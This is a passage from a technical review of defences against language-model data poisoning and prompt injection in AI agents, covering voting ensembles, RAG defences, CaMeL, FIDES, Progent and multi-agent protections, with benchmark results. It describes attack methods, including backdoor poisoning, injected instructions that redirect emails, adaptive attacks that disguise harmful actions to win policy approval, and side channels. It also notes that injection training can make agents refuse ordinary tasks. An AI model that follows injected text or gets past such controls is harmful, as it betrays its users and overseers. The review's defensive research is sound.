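| Large | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
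| Large | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Tiny | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| Tiny | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Voting can therefore help well beyond its guarantee, but how far depends on the attack. Wang and Feizi attribute the extra protection to each model seeing fewer poisoned examples, even though the poisoned share of its training data is about the same. If a backdoor needs a certain number of examples to work, the attacker has to get that many into the training data of enough models to win the vote.

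This fits the finding that language models of different sizes learned a backdoor from about the same number of poisoned documents. If a developer split the training data among ten language models and each needed 250 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor, an attacker might have to plant about 2,500 to reach all ten. None of these studies tested this scenario.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, roughly, that if learning a task takes *n* clean examples, no method can withstand more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. If the conjecture is right, training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

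### Why this is hard to do for a large language model

All of these experiments used image classifiers. An answer is guaranteed against 250 added documents only if the winner leads by at least 500 votes, so a developer would need at least 500 models even if all of them agreed. Splitting 10 trillion tokens among 500 models gives each one 20 billion. At about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading model. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer.

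Free text is also difficult to vote on, because two language models can give equally good answers in different words. The method is better suited to tasks with few possible answers, such as labeling images from a fixed list or deciding whether a document is spam.

### Filtering and provenance

Filtering is meant to remove poisoned data before training. At the pass rate measured in the study of poisoned web comments, an attacker would need to plant about 18 times as many comments as without filters. That makes the attack harder but doesn't cap its effect, because the attacker can plant more.

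A filter might well have removed Wang and Feizi's poisoned images, which had a patch in the middle and usually the wrong label. Voting doesn't rely on such signs, so it also limits the influence of poison that looks ordinary.

*Provenance* records show where and when each piece of data was collected. They let a developer limit how much any one source contributes, or remove a source's text and retrain if it turns out to be poisoned, but they can't show that a text is trustworthy.

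Provenance can also support a guarantee. Wang and Feizi describe an earlier method, Temporal Aggregation, that trains each model on data from a different period. If the dates are reliable, it guarantees that an attacker cannot change an answer when the attack starts too late or doesn't last long enough. Because this guarantee depends on time, thousands of documents inserted in one period need not affect more models than a single document would. None of the language-model poisoning experiments described earlier tested provenance records, so the case for using them against such poisoning rests mostly on reasoning.

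### Answering from each passage separately

Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which a search adds relevant passages to the model's context. One malicious passage can therefore influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, and the system then combines the answers.

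Two methods can combine free text from separate runs of the model. One counts how many of the answers contain each important word, then has the model write a final answer using only the frequent ones. The other builds the final answer one token at a time by adding up the probabilities that the runs give each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one malicious passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

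Most of the tests used ten passages, one of them malicious. On questions about recent news, one version answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, the answer would provably stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained.

Actual attacks did much less damage than the worst case the proof allows. Prompt injection succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 66% to 100% for ordinary RAG. Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The guarantee disappeared when half of the passages were malicious, because the honest passages were no longer a majority.

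Reducing answers to keywords loses information, which is a problem for longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets tie for largest, it favors documents that the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads the chosen documents together.

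The chosen set is provably very likely to contain no malicious document if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the contradiction detector is accurate enough. With 20 documents, 4 of them malicious, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 3% of the time, and this limit gets lower as the number of documents grows.

The detector Shen and colleagues used scored about 91% on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests involve a somewhat different task, so the scores don't establish whether the requirement holds. Shen and colleagues do report that their method resisted attacks better than earlier methods in their experiments.

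*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents small combinations of passages as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, then finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the combinations. It gives the model a weighted average of the passages in the combination at the cluster's centre. This avoids generating a separate answer for each passage.

The method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of poisoned passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, but a third poisoned passage reduces that to 21, which is less than half. With 20% of the passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one test set, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

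Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far poisoned text can shift the numbers that represent the passages. This does not guarantee that the answer stays the same, because a small shift could still change which name or date the model gives. They designed the system mainly for passages with false information rather than injected instructions.

### How the guarantees compare

| Design | Corruptions covered | What it guarantees | Beyond that number |
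|---|---|---|---|
| Dullien's flat array | One flipped bit in main memory | The flip adds at most 2.3 in a million to the attacker's chance of getting the secret | No proof, and replacing a whole password reveals the secret |
| ECC | One flip per block, or two if an error message is acceptable | Programs don't receive a false value | A false value can go unnoticed |
| Splitting the data and voting | Half the gap between the top two answers | The same answer as without the poison | The answer may change, though this often takes much more poison |
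| RobustRAG | A chosen number of passages, usually one in ten | A correct answer to some of the questions | Fewer questions have a guarantee, and none do at five in ten |
| ReliabilityRAG | A fifth of the documents, given an accurate detector | The chosen documents are probably all honest | Malicious documents may enter the chosen set |
| PRA-RAG | Fewer than would affect half of the combinations | A limited shift in the numbers that represent the passages | No limit on the shift |

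Dullien's proof covers every series of inputs to his server, but the protection from voting varies from question to question. A vote of 61 to 39 withstands ten poisoned examples, while a vote of 51 to 49 may not withstand even one. An average over many questions can therefore hide those whose answers an attacker could easily change.

The value of any of these guarantees also depends on how hard it is for an attacker to exceed the number of corruptions it covers. Publishing an eleventh poisoned document takes little more effort than publishing the tenth. Getting several malicious pages into the top ten search results is much harder, and Xiang, Shen and their colleagues rely on this when they assume that most passages are not malicious. Flipping two bits in one block seemed hard on graphics cards until GPUThor did it hundreds of times.

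Voting also needs several independent sources that address the same question. When a user asks an assistant to deal with a single email, there are no other passages to outvote it.

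## Can a design limit what a misled agent is able to do?

When voting can't help, a developer can try to stop the model from following instructions in the text it reads, or limit what the agent can do if the model follows them.

### Defences inside the model

One way to protect the model is *spotlighting*, which marks untrusted text with special delimiters or formatting and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Developers also train models on examples of injections, so that the models learn to keep working on the user's task when they encounter one. Some developers add a *detector*, a separate classifier that checks the text for injections before the model acts on it.

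Many of these defences looked nearly perfect against fixed collections of attacks. Real attackers can study a defence and change their approach when an attempt fails, and an *adaptive* evaluation lets testers do the same. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences this way, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The rate was above 95% for spotlighting and 96% for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The designers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

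Repeated attempts also help attackers. In a test cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate was lower, so some situations resist attack much better than others, but an attacker who can keep trying will still get through in most of them.

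Training on a larger collection of attacks does not reliably help. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack two small models on 560 practice tasks. They retrained each model on the successful attacks that each tool had found. They then tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, office work and the workplace chat service Slack. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of three new attacks hijacked:

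| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct examples | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct examples | 6 | 8 |

PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks on Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but reinforcement learning on the larger collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack. The Llama results add little, because the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671) and the results differed by only one or two tasks. The finding that training on more attacks can leave an agent easier to hijack therefore depends mainly on one comparison, 19 tasks against 11.

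Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the result also doesn't mean that training made the agent worse than no training.

He and colleagues suspect that an attack tool that finds one effective technique keeps reusing it in different words. An agent trained on thousands of these versions learns to resist that technique and little else. They built PIPETTE, a system that sorts attacks by technique and rewards the tool for finding new techniques. Against an agent trained with PIPETTE, attackers with about 250 attempts per task hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

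Training can also make agents less useful, because they may learn to stop whenever a text looks suspicious. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training on the two tools' attacks and between 15% and 30% afterwards. PIPETTE avoided this loss in Qwen3-4B, which completed 62% of tasks before training and 65% afterwards. But even good training doesn't limit what happens when an attacker finds a technique it missed.

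### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that enforces limits outside the model. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a summary. Ordinary software carries out the plan, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each action.

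Suppose a user asks an agent to email the notes from Tuesday's planning meeting to a colleague, Priya, with a short summary. The plan might be:

1. Find the notes in the user's files.
2. Have the model without tools summarise them.
3. Look up Priya's address in the user's contacts.
4. Email the notes and the summary to that address.

Now suppose someone has edited the notes to mislead the agent:

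| What the edited notes try to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Make the agent delete the file | Nothing, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the notes has no tools |
| Send the notes to a stranger | Nothing, because the address comes from the user's contacts |
| Change the date of the next meeting | The summary may give Priya the false date |
| Suppress the summary | Priya may receive an empty one |

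The labels matter more if the user asks the agent to send the notes to "the organiser named in them". The plan has the same kinds of steps, but the address now comes from the notes. An attacker who changes the address can redirect the email without adding a step, much like attacks on ordinary programs that leave control flow intact. A fixed plan would not stop this, but CaMeL's label shows that the address came from an untrusted document, so the policy can block the email or require the user to confirm it.

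According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and stopped every injection within its threat model. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two *side channels*, which leak information in ways the labels don't cover. In one, an attacker can infer information from whether the program stops with an error.

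### Patterns for building agents

CaMeL is an example of a more general approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still affect |
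|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing the model decides |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads untrusted text | The values that the actions use |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Values that the planner passes on without reading them |
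| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that ordinary software runs | Values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the context once a step has used it | Earlier steps, but not later ones |

CaMeL combines the dual-LLM pattern with code that a model writes in advance. The map-reduce pattern resembles RobustRAG but is meant to control actions.

The patterns differ a lot in how much they let an agent do. An action selector suits a help desk with a dozen standard requests, but it could not write Priya's summary because it never reads the notes. The other patterns let the agent do more, but they also give an attacker more to influence.

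### FIDES: two labels and two rules

CaMeL's labels belong to an older field, *information-flow control*, which labels data by origin or secrecy and enforces rules on where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. FIDES gives every piece of data an *integrity* label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which lists the people who may read the data.

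When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Priya may read one file and Ben, Priya and Lee may read another, only Ben and Priya may read a summary of both.

FIDES can then enforce two rules:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted data alone determined it.
- Information may go to a recipient only if its label lists that recipient as a permitted reader.

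The first rule prevents an injection from choosing the action. The second limits the damage even without the first, because a hijacked agent still can't send a file to someone who has no right to it. A developer can also apply the first rule to only part of an action. For an email, the policy might require the decision to send it and the recipient to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the message. Otherwise the agent could never send Priya a summary of notes that other people can edit.

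A simple agent with these labels soon gets stuck. The model's next step may depend on anything in its context, so one untrusted email makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing only the variable's name to the planning model, which can pass the variable to another tool without reading the email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context.

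Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the data. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. The planner can use a separate model without tools to check the email for a proposal, and the software restricts that model's reply to yes or no. The email can then pass at most one bit of information to the planner. With three permitted replies, the limit would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

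A one-bit answer leaves no room for a new instruction, but it can still trigger a harmful action. An agent that pays every invoice that a model classifies as genuine will pay a fake one after a single wrong answer. The restriction therefore protects the agent only if every permitted answer leads to an acceptable action.

### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The last four columns show the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

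| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent with labels and rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with its rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper's main result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under the same rules. But averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. Switching to o1, an early reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, because o1 handled the variables better.

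The rules should block some of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which no label can make safe if anyone else can edit the file.

The zeros in the table depend partly on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data and counted attacks. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels covered every attack in the test. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. The benchmark's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after checking them by hand. One category they excluded was an action that the policy allowed.

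Finally, the labels follow data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds a certain sum, the supplier learns something about the budget just from receiving the email. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because closing it would prevent the agent from taking almost any publicly visible action after reading something confidential.

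### Progent: permissions for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the action itself instead of the history of the data. A policy is a list of rules about tools and the values the agent gives them. One rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is Priya. Rules that forbid an action take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any action that no rule covers. When Progent blocks an action, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

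A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, but the agent often needs more permissions later. Suppose a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list in a colleague's email. The first policy lets the agent find only that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's own Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read other emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, which would require another permission.

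Both requests for more permissions arrive in text that the agent has read. Progent therefore treats every increase in permissions as sensitive. If A(*P*) is the set of actions that a policy *P* allows, Progent adopts a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*),

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one does. A program that settles logical questions makes this comparison, so a misled language model can't affect the result. Any other change needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the updates did.

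Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. To imitate a careless user, the researchers set the system to approve every request for more permissions, so the 1.0% depended on how well the language model wrote the rules, not on the approval requirement. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies and every expansion of permissions, no attack succeeded.

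*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies, which is error-prone, and that an attacker's text may cause an update to loosen the rules. Shi and colleagues address the second problem with the approval step, but this helps only if the person asked to approve a bad change refuses it.

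*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design that combines the approaches of Progent and FIDES. Just before each action, it checks where the action's inputs came from and whether the user's request authorised its effects. On eight benchmarks, agents lost at most three percentage points of usefulness, and all 30 attacks in a small adaptive test failed. However, the tested version can restore an action that one of the checks has blocked, and the strongest proof covers a stricter version that was not tested.

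### Allowing a short list of actions

Progent blocks every action that isn't explicitly permitted, because nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Blocking known bad commands has the same weakness as blocking a single exploit technique, since an attacker can switch to one that isn't blocked. A list of permitted actions only has to cover what the task needs.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to OpenClaw, the agent that the intruder installed in the Cline attack. In its scenario, a developer uses OpenClaw to answer customer support emails, and a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' records. The paper scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies them, which gives the unprotected agent the maximum score of 9.

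Running the agent's commands in a container without network access left the score at 9, because the agent could still send data out through its messaging tool, which ran outside the container, or through an image link, as in EchoLeak. The score fell to 3 only when the agent was limited to approved email recipients and suspicious links were removed from its answers. The likelihood of injection stayed high because a support agent has to read customers' emails.

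Permissions can also prevent accidents. In another scenario, the agent writes a faulty database command that changes far more bookings than the developer intended. Giving the agent read-only access prevents this and cuts the risk score from 6 to 3. These scores are expert judgements rather than measured attack rates, but they show why a developer has to consider every way out of a system.

### Narrow messages between agents

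Messages between agents can also be restricted. Agents often communicate in ordinary language, so the receiving software has no precise test of whether a message is valid. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) applies LangSec's advice with a language simple enough for a parser with a stack to check completely.

CBCL has eight basic message types, including ones for asking a question, replying and reporting an error. Agents can add message types for a particular field, such as one for tracking a shipment. Each new type is a template that turns into a basic message, and agents can send each other the definitions. Such extensions could easily make the language too complex to check, so every definition has to obey three rules:

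- A template can't refer to itself, directly or through other templates.
- It must stay within fixed limits, including 8,192 characters of output and 64 levels of nesting.
- It can't redefine the eight basic types.

The first rule prevents runaway growth. If a message expanded into two copies of itself and the software repeated the expansion, there would be 8,192 (2¹³) copies after 13 rounds. O'Connor also requires each message in an extension to begin with the extension's name. The parser uses that name to choose the right set of rules, so adding an extension doesn't create ambiguity.

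O'Connor used the proof checker Lean to prove 176 theorems about the design. These include proofs that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows, and that the language stays within the deterministic context-free class when extensions are added. The main software is a separate program, which O'Connor tested against a parser built from the proofs.

This protects the parser, but a valid message can still carry an injected instruction in a quoted sentence. O'Connor acknowledges that the guarantees cover neither the meaning of messages nor the actions of tools. CBCL would help most where agents can express their messages as numbers, names and fixed choices.

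### Testing Progent with an adaptive attacker

The defences inside the model also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for external defences comes from the same kind of fixed test. In June 2026 they reported an adaptive test of Progent, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies. Their attack disguised a harmful action as a necessary part of the task, so that the policy model would permit it. The figures are averages of three runs:

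| Measure | Unprotected | Progent, ordinary attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success in banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success in Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success in office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up, but the test was fairly easy. On Slack, the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the instruction also made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They did not try attacks that use only permitted actions, or attacks optimised with access to the model's weights. They also build security products based on this kind of defence, though they are open about the weaknesses of their test.

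Shi and colleagues had already run adaptive attacks on Progent with GPT-4o, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. The two studies agree on security but differ on usefulness. Shi and colleagues found little loss, while the small model failed about 40% of the tasks it had previously completed. The small model probably wrote worse policies, since it had to decide in advance which actions each task would need. Progent also made about 15 times as many language-model calls per task.

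### Defending a group of agents

A defence built around one agent may miss instructions that travel between several. In September 2026, Paul and Nandy, in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), reported tests on six agents that worked together on financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 texts for each, on three models from 2024, and used the highest success rate for each type. They then added four defences, separately and together:

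| Defence | Through user input | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on each agent's inputs and outputs | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
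| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defence works mainly on one route, which is a reason to use them together. Paul and Nandy report that all four together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the results for the 14 attack types also gives 31.2% without the defences, but it gives 3.2% with all four. They do not explain the difference, but it is too small to change the conclusion.

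A *digital signature* proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, so it should stop an outsider who imitates an agent. But one of the attacks starts with an agent that has already followed an injected instruction, and that agent could sign its harmful message with a valid key. The record of earlier contributors might help the receiver reject the message, but Paul and Nandy don't test the record separately from the signature. The fall from 31% to 2.8% with signed messages is therefore better evidence for the signature and record together than for signatures alone.

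Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attacks and expect adaptive attackers to do better. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a process that took 4.8 seconds, so the delay is unlikely to stop companies from using them.

### Harm within the rules

None of these designs can detect whether a permitted action rests on true information. The false date in Priya's summary passes every check. An attacker could also persuade a shopping agent to choose one legitimate product over another, which Shi and colleagues state Progent cannot prevent. The agents that researchers steered towards a particular vendor with bit flips would be just as hard to catch, because they had permission to place every order.

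The designers reply that external controls should work alongside defences in the model. Shi and colleagues have some evidence for this. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, which is relatively resistant on its own, succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise treat misleading text as outside CaMeL's aims.

Several permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. Each action may be acceptable on its own, so a system that judges them separately would allow both. FIDES can catch this if the confidentiality label stays with the data, but a list of permitted tools needs an extra rule about what the agent has read.

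### Who writes the rules?

Someone has to decide which data is trusted, who may read it and what each agent may do. The usual assumption that a user's request is trustworthy fails if the user pastes in a stranger's text. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so forgetting a label weakens the protection.

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, try to derive the rules from documents a company already has, such as policies, job descriptions and the agent's configuration. They turn these into a profile of the agent's purpose, in which company policy takes priority over the agent's role, and the role over the developer's settings. With the profile, a classifier was better at telling ordinary requests from attacks and from requests outside the agent's job. Its average score across four categories,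 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 45% to 79%.

This could help people write policies, but it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that FIDES and Progent are designed to provide. A classifier still makes mistakes, and the company's documents may be incomplete or contradict one another.

### Tasks that no fixed plan fits

The hardest tasks for these designs are those in which the agent's choice of actions depends on something it has to read first. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks in this category, but only 5% of its office tasks. A benchmark with few such tasks makes strict separation seem less limiting than it would be in practice.

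*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called AgentPI and uses it to test eight defences. None was secure, useful and fast at the same time. Some of the defences that controlled actions took up to three times as much computation. Others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

The designers have partial answers. FIDES lets the planner learn a yes-or-no fact, Progent can add permissions during a task, and CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an action. Each lets the agent do more by letting what it has read influence what happens next. Confirmation also depends on the user's attention, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading closely. Progent's approval requests are infrequent, which should help.

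In some tasks, though, the user deliberately gives someone else some control over the agent, for example by telling it to carry out a colleague's to-do list. A label can record who wrote the list, but not which items the user would have agreed to.
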